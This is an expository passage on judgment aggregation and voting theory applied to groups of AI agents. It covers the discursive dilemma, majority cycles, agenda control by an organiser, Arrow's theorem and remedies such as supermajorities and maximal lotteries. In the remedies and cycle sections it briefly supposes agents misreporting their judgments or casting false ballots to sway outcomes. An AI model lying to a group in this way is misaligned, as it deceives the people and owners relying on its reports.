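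This problem is called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes its first example from legal scholars, who had noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges may accept each point while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit's work helped found the field of judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine yes-or-no answers to connected questions.

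The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A long-running group of agents faces the same difficulty whenever a new vote depends on decisions already in the group's log. Each vote can look reasonable on its own, and somebody has to compare the records to see the inconsistency.

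An inconsistent group can't reliably act on its own conclusions. The philosopher Christian List, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, says in an interview about swarms of AI agents (*Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman, 2026) that a group counts as an agent itself only if it represents its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment in pursuit of them. List thinks that only suitably organised groups meet these conditions. If majorities among three agents hold that an update is ready but shouldn't launch, the group doesn't meet the first requirement, because its combined description of the update is contradictory. One of the agents may be right about the update, but the majority votes don't identify which one.

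### List and Pettit's impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more voters that must judge two independent statements, P and Q, together with the statement "P and Q" and its negation. In the launch case, P is "the tests passed" and Q is "the rollback is ready".

List and Pettit proved that no procedure satisfying three conditions always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. "Complete" means that, for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation, and "deductively closed" means that the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts. The conditions are that the procedure works for every combination of voters' judgments, as long as each voter's are consistent and complete (universal domain), that it treats all voters alike (anonymity), and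 that it decides each statement solely by who accepts it, applying the same standard to every statement (systematicity).

The launch case is enough to prove the theorem for three agents. Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". The procedure can't depend on which two agents accept a statement or which statement it is, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because that means accepting "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q".

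The same argument works for nine agents. Suppose four accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and three accept neither. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have five supporters. Even-sized groups fail more simply, because when half the agents accept P and half reject it, the procedure must accept both P and its negation or reject both.

Later theorems show that the choice of conditions matters less than one might hope. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes a result by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees. If the group drops anonymity and keeps the other requirements, the only procedures left make one fixed voter's judgments the group's judgments. However, majority answers can be inconsistent only if some set of three or more possible answers is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent when any one answer is removed. "The tests passed", "the rollback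 is ready" and "don't launch" form such a set under the launch policy. Majority answers to questions with no logical connection are consistent, although the combination may still be unpopular, as the vote on login features showed.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy gives up at least one of the theorem's requirements. The results for the three agents are as follows:

| Procedure | Tests passed? | Rollback ready? | Launch? |
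|---|---|---|---|
| Premises first | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the launch only | no answer | no answer | no |
| Fixed order: launch, tests, rollback | yes | no | no |
| Fixed order: launch, rollback, tests | no | yes | no |
| More than two thirds for any answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Least total disagreement | tie | tie | tie |

Under the premises-first procedure, the agents vote on the tests and the rollback and then follow the policy. The answers are always consistent if the premises are logically independent, and the owners can see the reasons for the decision. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), a university summary of new work by List and the economist Franz Dietrich, also mentions settling key questions first and says the work applies to groups of AI agents. But in this case the procedure approves a launch that two of the three agents opposed. With a third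 condition, such as having an engineer on call, it can override everyone. If each agent thinks a different condition is unmet, all three conditions pass by 2 to 1, and the group launches an update that every agent wanted to stop. List and Pettit give an example with the same pattern, in which employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

A launch of this kind would make it hard to assign responsibility for any harm. In the interview, List discusses "responsibility gaps", where nobody can trace a harm to a particular person's action, and compares AI systems with corporations, which the law can hold liable as a whole. If the update failed, every agent would be on record as having judged against launching, so an investigator would have to examine the procedure and whoever chose it.

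If the agents vote only on the launch, the result matches the majority's view, but the group takes no position on the conditions. The owners learn that the update isn't ready, but not whether to repeat the tests or repair the rollback. If the agents instead vote on each question in a fixed order, earlier answers limit later ones. Once they reject the launch and accept the tests, they have to conclude that the rollback isn't ready, even though two of the three think it is. If they vote on the rollback before the tests, they have to reject the tests instead. An organiser who sets the order can therefore decide which team has to do more work.

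Requiring a supermajority also prevents contradictions. List shows that if the largest set of answers of the kind described above contains k of them, the group can safely accept any answer with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Here k is 3, so an answer needs more than two thirds. No three such majorities can contradict one another, because at least one agent would have to belong to all three and contradict itself. Three agents would have to be unanimous, and nine would need seven votes. This rule can end in stalemate. Under it the three agents accept none of the answers, so the group needs a default. Not launching seems sensible if a bad launch would do more harm than a delay.

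Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the agents' own, as Kemeny's rule does for rankings. In the launch case, each agent's set of answers has a total disagreement of 4 with the others' sets, and "no" to all three questions has a total of 5. The agents' three sets therefore tie, and one of them includes launching. The rule does better when there are three conditions and each agent thinks a different one is unmet. Launching then has a total disagreement of 6, against 4 for each agent's own answers, so the group doesn't launch however it breaks the tie. Like Kemeny's rule, distance-based rules can be slow to compute when there are many connected questions.

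List and Pettit also consider changing the group's opinions or giving one voter authority. Suppose the number of agents is odd and they can be placed in a single line so that, for every question, those who answer yes are all at one end. The majority's answers then match those of the middle agent, so they can't contradict each other. Discussion might bring the agents' views into this pattern, and for the launch the agents could share the test logs before voting. But designers can't rely on that happening. Giving one agent the final say always prevents contradictions, but it no longer treats the companies equally. A milder version gives that agent the final say only when the group's answers conflict.

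Most of the remedies that keep every agent's vote also give agents a reason to lie. Under the premises-first procedure, agent 2 thinks the tests passed but opposes the launch because of the rollback. If it falsely reports that the tests failed, a majority rejects the first condition and the update doesn't launch. List cites a general result by Dietrich and List that a voting rule prevents voters from gaining by this kind of lying if and only if it decides each statement only from the votes on it and never counts additional votes for a statement against it. Supermajority rules meet these two requirements, so the group can avoid contradictions and this incentive to lie if it is willing to leave some questions undecided.

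## Majority cycles and the control of agendas

On the nine agents' original ballots, the pairwise majorities rank the plans consistently, with the reorganisation (B) first, the new module (C) second and the patch (A) third. Suppose the three companies that most want the new module now decide that, if they can't have it, they would rather patch the old code than pay to reorganise it. The other six ballots stay the same.

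| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A now beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, which is a majority cycle. The group has no Condorcet winner, and whichever plan it adopts, at least five agents prefer the same alternative. A single company's change of mind would have been enough to create the cycle, since A would then have beaten B by 5 to 4. An agent can also create a cycle on purpose by casting a false ballot, as the later section on misreporting discusses.

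### Consistent agents, inconsistent group

The smallest example needs three agents. Agent 1 ranks the plans A, B, C; agent 2 ranks them B, C, A; and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These three 2-to-1 majorities form a cycle. Condorcet published this discovery, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785.

Each agent's ranking is consistent, so any agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But the majorities for A over B and for B over C are different pairs of agents that share only agent 1, and one agent out of three can't decide the vote between A and C. Two majorities always share at least one member, but the overlap may be far too small to be a majority. The launch decision in the previous section failed in the same way, because each answer had majority support but no agent belonged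 to all of the majorities.

### How often cycles occur

If three agents each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) point out in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* that a majority cycle can run in only two directions. For each direction, the agents must hold the three rotations of one ranking (such as ABC, BCA and CAB), one each, and there are six ways to assign them. So 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

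The chance rises with the number of agents, but not by much. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the known probabilities that a Condorcet winner exists when every ranking is equally likely. Subtracting them from 1 gives the chance that there is none:

| Number of agents | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
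| 9 | 7.8% | 22.4% | 33.0% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 36.9% |

With ten options and very many agents, the chance is 49%. With three options, the three pairwise votes have eight possible sets of results, two of which are cycles, so deciding each vote by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The figures for three options are lower than that because, as Harrison-Trainor explains, the votes aren't independent. Every ballot is a consistent order, so if A beats B, it probably also beats C.

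A Condorcet winner is much less likely when the list of options is long. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) describes a result by Robert May and Lisa Sauermann that, for a fixed group of 2k − 1 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−(k−1)/k</sup> as the number of options n grows. For nine agents, k is 5, so once the list is long, doubling it cuts the chance by about 43%. A group that needs a full ranking is even less likely to get one, because the options below a Condorcet winner can still form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a cycle somewhere in the list approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added.

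All these figures assume random rankings, but real preferences are rarely random. Voters often agree that some options are bad, or judge them all on one scale, such as cost. Random rankings also give no option an advantage, so the pairwise votes tend to be close. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that near-ties make cycles more likely. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review by Gehrlein and Lepelley of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". It also cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters prefer options close to their own position in a shared space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty.

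However, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that cycles can be more likely than they are under fully random rankings. If three agents each draw at random from only the three rankings in the table above, the chance of a cycle is 6 in 27, four times the chance when they draw from all six. Most of the evidence that cycles are rare also comes from large electorates. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked polls, found cycles in 17% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. Groups of software agents are usually closer in size to the smaller polls. Agents built on one model and given one goal will probably agree too much to form cycles, but agents with nine different owners may not agree that much.

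### Whoever orders the votes can pick the winner

Committees often vote on two options at a time. The winner of the first vote meets the third option, the winner of that vote meets the fourth, and so on. A language model that compares drafts in pairs and keeps the better one follows the same procedure. If a Condorcet winner exists and every agent votes according to its ranking, that option wins in any order. In a cycle, the order decides:

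| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 7 to 2 | C beats A, 5 to 4 | C |
| B beats C, 6 to 3 | A beats B, 7 to 2 | A |
| C beats A, 5 to 4 | B beats C, 6 to 3 | B |

The plan that enters last always wins, so an organiser who wants the new module can get it by holding the vote between the patch and the reorganisation first. The log will still record a genuine majority for every vote.

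Agents that look ahead can change the result, but the organiser can still obtain any plan by choosing the order. Suppose the order in the first row is public. If A wins the first vote, C will win the second, but if B wins the first, it will also win the second. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B. Six of the nine agents prefer B, so the group gets B if all nine see this. By the same reasoning, the second order leads to C and the third to A.

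*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an organiser who drafts each proposal after seeing the last result, rather than announcing an order. In its example, three voters choose among four policies, w, x, y and z. Voter 1 ranks them z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w; and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. Policy z is in force, and the organiser, who doesn't vote, likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The organiser proposes y, then x, then w. If the voters consider only the vote in front of them, each proposal passes by 2 to 1. The group ends with w, although all three voters prefer z, the policy they started with.

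Earlier work suggested that foresight protects voters. If the organiser must announce the whole sequence in advance, it can move far-sighted voters in this example no further than x. Ali and colleagues show that voters lose this protection when the organiser can adapt the sequence as voting proceeds. With three rounds to go, the voters know that accepting y will lead to x and then to w, and that if they reject it, the organiser will propose y again and then x, and both will pass. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending with w and ending with x. Neither vote would let them keep z, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

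Their general theorem requires that, for every policy other than the organiser's favourite, there is another that both the organiser and a majority prefer. If this condition holds and there are enough rounds, the organiser gets the favourite policy whatever was in force at the start. The condition fails for many simple choices, but side payments make it hold for any choice under majority rule, and three rounds are then enough. The voting must also end after a finite number of rounds, though the agents need not know at the start which round will be the last. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which proposals could go on forever and the organiser had much less power.

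A controller program that drafts amendments and has other agents vote on them one by one is in the same position as this organiser. Such programs usually have a deadline or a fixed number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that the organiser knows everyone's preferences, which is plausible if the controller can read the agents' instructions or has watched them vote many times.

### McKelvey's theorem

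In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes over plans represented as points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the budgets for two activities. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers plans closer to it. McKelvey showed that if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, then a finite series of proposals, each beating the one before it by a majority, can lead from any point to any other.

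Suppose three agents set the monthly machine time for tests and for security scans. Agent 1 wants no change, agent 2 wants 10 more hours of tests, and agent 3 wants 10 more hours of scans. They start from a sensible compromise of 3 more hours of each, and an organiser makes four proposals:

| Vote | Change in tests | Change in scans | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +3 hours | +3 hours | |
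| 1 | +6 | +6 | agents 2 and 3 |
| 2 | −5 | +6 | agents 1 and 3 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | agents 1 and 2 |
| 4 | +14 | +14 | agents 2 and 3 |

In each vote, the plan moves closer to the ideals of the two agents in favour and further from the third's. After four votes, the group buys 14 more hours of each, which is more than any agent wanted of either. All three agents are now further from their ideals than at the start. They would vote unanimously to return to the compromise, but only if somebody proposed it.

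The method works because two agents' ideal points define a line, and both agents accept a new plan that is directly across this line from the current one and slightly closer to it. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* describes the same steps for five voters, with the organiser recruiting a different group of three for each vote. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the theorem from preferences based on distance to any preferences that vary continuously, provided no two voters' preferences coincide in any region.

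The theorem's main condition is that every point loses to some other point in a majority vote, which is nearly always true with an odd number of voters. A median line is one with no more than half the ideal points on either side. A point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which requires an almost perfect balance of voters around the centre. When that balance exists, majority voting can be stabilising. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, studied even-sized groups of four or more voters with a single unbeaten policy inside the space. They proved that some finite series of majority votes leads to that policy from any starting point.

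McKelvey's theorem implies an all-powerful organiser only under further assumptions, which *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out. The organiser must know every voter's preferences. The voters must vote for any improvement, however slight, and must not look ahead. The plan in force must enter the voting first, and the organiser must be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different from one another.

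Feld and colleagues also show that the route may be impractically long. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk is small when the voters are nearly balanced, and no vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by more than twice its radius. In the example the radius is about 2.9 hours, so each vote can move the outcome outward by at most 5.9 hours. To reach a distant plan, the organiser would need many proposals that jump back and forth across the space. Human legislators would notice and lose patience. A group of agents that can hold a thousand votes in a minute has less protection, unless somebody limits the number of votes.

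### Groups that never settle

A cycle can also do harm without an organiser. Suppose the nine agents agree to switch plans whenever a majority prefers the new one. If they start with A, a majority will replace it with C, then C with B, then B with A again, and the library will never get a stable login system. This happens even though the agents never change their ballots. A later section covers agents that revise their votes in rounds.

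Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, found the same problem in self-improving AI systems. These systems repeatedly rewrite their own prompt, and a rule decides whether each rewrite replaces the current version. Suppose the system handles three categories of task, and the rule accepts a rewrite that scores higher in at least two of them. Three versions have the following scores:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Average |
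|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Version 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Version 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Version 2 is better than version 1 in categories 2 and 3, so the rule accepts it. Version 3 then beats version 2 in categories 1 and 3, and version 1 beats version 3 in categories 1 and 2. Each replacement gains 0.3 in two categories and loses 0.6 in the third, and after three accepted replacements the system is back at version 1. The categories act as the voters. The scores are exact, so better measurement wouldn't prevent the cycle.

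Hamm and Zhang constructed this example, and the system cycles only if it proposes the versions in this order. A system that kept producing new rewrites might leave the cycle by chance. But many real systems ask a language model which of two versions is better, and the model's answers need not be consistent across pairs. Developers can detect a cycle by saving old versions and checking each new one against them.

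### Cycles in benchmark data

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in published test results for language models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as run by the HELM project, which records several metrics for each model. The metrics are the voters and the language models are the options. In formal logic, for example, three older models have these results:

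| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If faster and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

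That number is a poor measure of how common cycles are. For each subject, the search tried every set of three models with each of the 20 ways of choosing three metrics out of six. With 22 models there are 1,540 such sets, which gives up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a cycle in any one of them was enough for the subject to count. A second analysis fixed the models and metrics in advance. Among 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, 93.7% produced a consistent majority ranking, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. With three metrics and nine models, 80% did, compared with 14% for random rankings.

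When the metrics were three measures of accuracy, they always gave a consistent ranking, but one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so only 81% of the time. Because metrics have no interests and don't choose their ballots, these results can't show how often groups of agents would form cycles, but they suggest that the risk is greatest when voters pursue different goals, as the nine companies' agents do.

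### Preferences along a single line

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The winner is then the favourite of the middle voter, when voters are ordered by where their favourites lie on the line.

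The nine agents' original ballots are single-peaked when the plans are ordered by how much code they change (patch, reorganise, replace). Four agents rank A first, two rank B first and three rank C first, so the fifth agent in this order favours B, the Condorcet winner. The new ballots are not single-peaked in this order because three companies want either the largest change or the smallest, and like the middle plan least. No other order works either, since preferences over three options are single-peaked exactly when at least one option is nobody's last choice, and every plan in the new table is somebody's last choice.

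No voting rule can make agents' preferences single-peaked. An operator could accept only ballots that fit a given line, but that would force some agents to misstate their preferences. Plans with several independent parts usually don't fit on one line, which is why McKelvey's theorem requires at least two dimensions. Gordienko and colleagues found that none of 80 datasets comparing classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of running time were single-peaked, although 40 still gave a consistent majority ranking.

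A group can avoid a cycle even if some ballots do not fit the line. *Partial single peakedness*, by Feld and Grofman, analyzes net preferences, which are those left after exactly opposite ballots cancel out. If one agent ranks the plans A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, their ballots cancel out in every pairwise vote. A group can therefore disagree sharply without forming a cycle if its disagreements are mostly between opposites.

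### Rules that break cycles

If a group collects full rankings, counts every pairwise vote at once, and applies a rule that resolves any cycle, nobody controls the order of the votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that any method that always returns a single option must break any cycle somewhere, so the question is which majority to overrule.

Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first. It accepts A over B (7 to 2) and B over C (6 to 3), then rejects C over A (5 to 4) because it would complete the cycle, so A wins. Schulze's rule compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest link. A beats C through B, and the weaker link in that chain has 6 votes. The only chain from C to A is the direct victory with 5 votes, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct victory over B has 7 votes and the weaker link in the chain from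 B through C to A has 5. A therefore wins under both rules.

The group gets a definite result that each owner can check, but five of the nine agents would rather have C, and they will know they are a majority. The choice of which options to list also regains some influence over the result. If somebody had removed B, a losing plan, C would have beaten A. No rule that follows the majority when there are only two options can avoid this in a three-way cycle, because whichever plan wins, removing one of the losers would let the other beat it. These rules also depend on the majorities being different sizes. In the three-agent cycle every vote is 2 to 1, so the tie-breaking order decides the winner.

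Simpler ways to break a cycle can have odd results. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In an example from Harrison-Trainor, it picks D even though every other option beats D, because D never loses by more than 5 votes and each of the others loses some contest by at least 7.

Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting options when there is no clear winner. The shortlist is the smallest group in which every option beats every option outside the group, and the final choice from it depends on the application's priorities. This works well when a few options in a long list form a cycle, but it doesn't help the nine agents, because their shortlist would contain all three plans.

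### A single score

A group that gives each option a single score and switches only to a higher-scoring option can't cycle, because every switch raises the score. Hamm and Zhang apply this to self-improving systems by comparing the average scores of different versions. The three versions in their example all average 0.6, so none replaces another. If the system tests each version on new questions, it must also require a gain larger than the measurement error. Otherwise, two versions of nearly equal quality could keep replacing each other by luck.

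An average score can rise while performance on one category of task falls. Hamm and Zhang ran 30 trials in which a language model edited prompts for a set of reasoning tasks. In 13 of them, the system at some point used a prompt that had lost performance on one category, even as the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final prompt, so checking only the end result would have missed it. None of the 30 trials had this problem when the rule also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far, but the system then accepted fewer improvements.

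Scores are harder to use between agents with different owners, because the companies have no common scale for reporting gains and losses. A score computed from the rankings, such as Borda's, avoids cycles but depends on which options are listed. Gordienko and colleagues averaged the metrics' rankings and found that adding one language model reversed the order of two others in 44 of 57 subjects. Some scores also hide the disagreement. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) object that the Bradley–Terry model, which fits one score per option to pairwise results, forces a consistent order on groups whose preferences may have none.

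### A protected status quo

A group can keep its present plan unless a large majority prefers a particular replacement. If a change needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, no cycle of k options is possible, for the same reason that this threshold prevents contradictory judgments. With three plans and nine agents, a change again needs seven votes. Only the vote for A over B is that large, so the group moves to A if it starts with B and otherwise keeps the plan it has.

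The outcome now depends heavily on the starting point, and any three agents can block a change that the other six want. The threshold also rises with the number of plans, and with nine or more plans, all nine agents must agree.

A milder version keeps simple majorities but requires the last vote to be between the surviving proposal and the status quo, the plan in force at the start. Feld and colleagues explain that the organiser can then obtain only plans that beat the status quo directly. In the example with machine time, the agents would reject 14 extra hours of each by three votes to none. The organiser can still choose among the plans that do beat the status quo, and may pick one that is only just acceptable to a bare majority.

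### Maximal lotteries

If every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, the group can choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that, on average, no single option would beat the one drawn in a pairwise vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the method for training language models on conflicting human preferences and traces it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Ma and colleagues describe it as the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an option and the score is the majority margin between the two options.

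For three options in a cycle, the solution takes a few lines. Let A beat B by a margin of r votes, B beat C by s, and C beat A by t, and let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three plans. A random draw has an average margin of ct − br against A, ar − cs against B, and bs − at against C. None of these may be negative, and in a cycle all three equal zero. The solution is:

a : b : c = s : t : r

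Each plan's probability is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two plans. In the three-agent cycle all the margins are equal, so each plan gets 1/3. The nine agents' new ballots have r = 5, s = 3 and t = 1, which gives A 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9. The lottery favours C, although ranked pairs chose A, because C beats A and loses only to B, which is unlikely to win because it loses so badly to A.

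When a Condorcet winner exists, it gets probability 1, so the lottery introduces chance only when there is a cycle or a tie. The probabilities can change abruptly, though, as the table shows for the three companies that moved B from second place to last:

| Companies that changed | A (patch) | B (reorganise) | C (new module) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 43% | 14% | 43% |
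| All three | 33% | 11% | 56% |

One ballot reduces B's chance of winning from certainty to 1 in 5. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to changes in the mix of voters, and proposes lotteries that give the best worst-case result across a range of plausible mixes.

Unlike a fixed tie-breaking order, the lottery treats all plans and all agents equally, but its result is unpredictable. Each owner can recompute the probabilities from the ballots but must trust the random draw. After the draw, a majority will still prefer some other plan, so the agents must commit in advance not to draw again. For a recurring decision, such as whose job runs first on a shared cluster, the companies can use the probabilities as shares of time. They draw only once for the login code, so a fair lottery could still leave four of the nine companies with the plan they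 like least.

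## Arrow's theorem and what it rules out

Pairwise majority voting compares two plans without regard to any third, but it can produce a cycle. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule break the cycle, but then removing a losing plan can change the winner. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for ranking three or more options avoids both faults without introducing a more serious one. Condorcet, Borda and others had studied the properties of particular voting rules, while Arrow started with a list of desirable properties and asked which procedures have all of them.

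### The theorem and its conditions

Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of agents. If a procedure returns a complete and transitive group ranking (possibly with ties) for every profile, and satisfies the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, then one agent is a dictator.

"Every profile" means the procedure can't reject any combination of ballots. "Complete" means the ranking compares every pair of plans, and "transitive" means that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Pairwise majority voting fails the transitivity requirement because it can produce cycles.

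The Pareto condition requires the group ranking to preserve any preference that all the agents share. If all nine agents rank the reorganisation (B) above the new module (C), the group ranking must too. A procedure that always returned the order C, B, A would fail this condition because it would still rank C above B.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how each agent orders those two. Borda's rule violates it. On the nine agents' original ballots, B has 11 points and the patch (A) has 8. If A's four supporters instead rank C second and B third, B falls to 7 points and drops below A, even though no agent has changed its order of A and B. Plurality also violates the condition, since C overtakes A if B's two supporters move C to first place.

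Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns what happens when the ballots change but the list of options stays fixed. Arrow illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the vote, which changes the list instead of the ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) treats the example as a mistake, though scholars have disagreed about whether Arrow confused two conditions.

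A dictator is an agent whose strict preferences appear in the group ranking whatever the others report. This must hold in every profile, so an agent that happens to get its way in one profile isn't a dictator. A procedure that copies agent 1's ballot satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship.

### A proof by decisive groups

The proof uses sets of agents that can force a result. A set is decisive for A over B if the final ranking puts A above B whenever all the set's members do, whatever the other agents report. The Pareto condition makes the full set of nine agents decisive for every pair. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a compact proof that some smaller set must also be decisive, and that repeating the argument leads to a single decisive agent.

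The argument first shows that a set of agents with power over one pair of plans has power over every pair. Suppose the final ranking puts A above B whenever the members of a set S rank A above B and everyone else ranks B above A. Now suppose the members of S rank the plans A, B, C, and all other agents put B first, with A and C in either order. The final ranking has A above B by assumption and B above C because all agents agree on that, so by transitivity it has A above C. By independence, the final order of A and C depends only on how each agent orders those two, and the agents outside S could order them either way. S is therefore decisive for A over C, meaning that the final ranking puts A above C whenever every member of S does.

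Now let the members of S rank the plans C, A, B, while everyone else puts A last. The final ranking has C above A by unanimity and A above B by assumption, so S is also decisive for C over B. Repeating these two arguments with the new pairs shows that S is decisive for all six ordered pairs.

Next, take any decisive set with at least two members, split it into two parts, and give the agents these ballots:

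| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 of the set | A | B | C |
| Part 2 of the set | B | C | A |
| All other agents | C | A | B |

The whole set ranks B above C, so the final ranking does too. If the final ranking also puts A above C, then part 1 has prevailed against everyone else, because only its members rank A above C. By the argument about pairs, part 1 is then decisive for every pair. If the final ranking does not put A above C, it must put B above A. Only part 2 ranks B above A, so part 2 is then decisive for every pair.

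Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Splitting the nine agents as evenly as possible each time leaves a single decisive agent, the dictator, after at most four splits. With infinitely many agents the splitting might never end, which is why the theorem holds only for a finite number of agents.

The ballots in the table reproduce Condorcet's paradox with sets of agents in place of single agents. Livson and colleagues describe recent proofs that connect the paradox exactly to Arrow's theorem, by showing that any procedure that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence and has no dictator must produce a cycle for some profile. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) derives the dictator differently, by showing that the overlap of any two decisive sets is also decisive. Two majorities of the nine agents can share just one member, so if every majority were decisive, that member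 would be decisive alone.

### Giving up a condition

A company that runs all nine agents could let one of them dictate without treating anybody unfairly, but nine separate companies could not. The definition of a dictator can also mislead when only some profiles are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig's ballot always matches at least one other, so majority voting always agrees with him. This technically makes him a dictator, even though he only copies others. A language-model agent that repeats its neighbour's ballot would be in the same position.

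The Pareto condition can conflict with a company's control over its own systems. Suppose two companies must decide where to try a risky debugging tool. The cautious company would prefer that nobody run it, but would rather run it on its own servers than let the other company run it. The eager company would most like the cautious company to run it, would next prefer to run it itself, and least wants it to go unused. If each has the final say over its own servers, the cautious company can reject running the tool there in favour of not using it, and the eager company can reject not using it in favour of running it itself. But both prefer the cautious company's servers to the eager company's, so the Pareto condition rules out the only remaining choice. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can avoid such conflicts for every set of preferences, so a designer who guarantees each company this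 control must sometimes accept a result that both like less than another.

Relaxing transitivity helps little. One way to relax it is to require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, not its ties, so A may tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. Allan Gibbard showed that every such procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions, leaving aside non-dictatorship, has one or more oligarchs. The group prefers one plan to another if all the oligarchs do, and never if any oligarch prefers the reverse. If all nine agents are oligarchs, the three plans tie on the original ballots, because the agents don't all rank any pair the same way. If only some agents are oligarchs, the others can never outvote them.

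The nine agents need only a winner, and Arrow's theorem doesn't directly cover rules that return one. It still applies indirectly because, as Grossi notes, any such rule also yields a ranking if the group repeatedly picks a winner and removes it. If the rule has no dictator and never picks a plan when all agents prefer another available plan, that ranking must violate independence. Instant runoff, for example, picks C on the original ballots. If A's four supporters rank the plans B, A, C instead, B wins with six first choices, although no agent has changed its order of B and C.

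A winner is easier to establish than a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared language models by majority vote, with accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters, and then resampled the exam questions behind the comparisons. Where the original majority ranking was consistent, its winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

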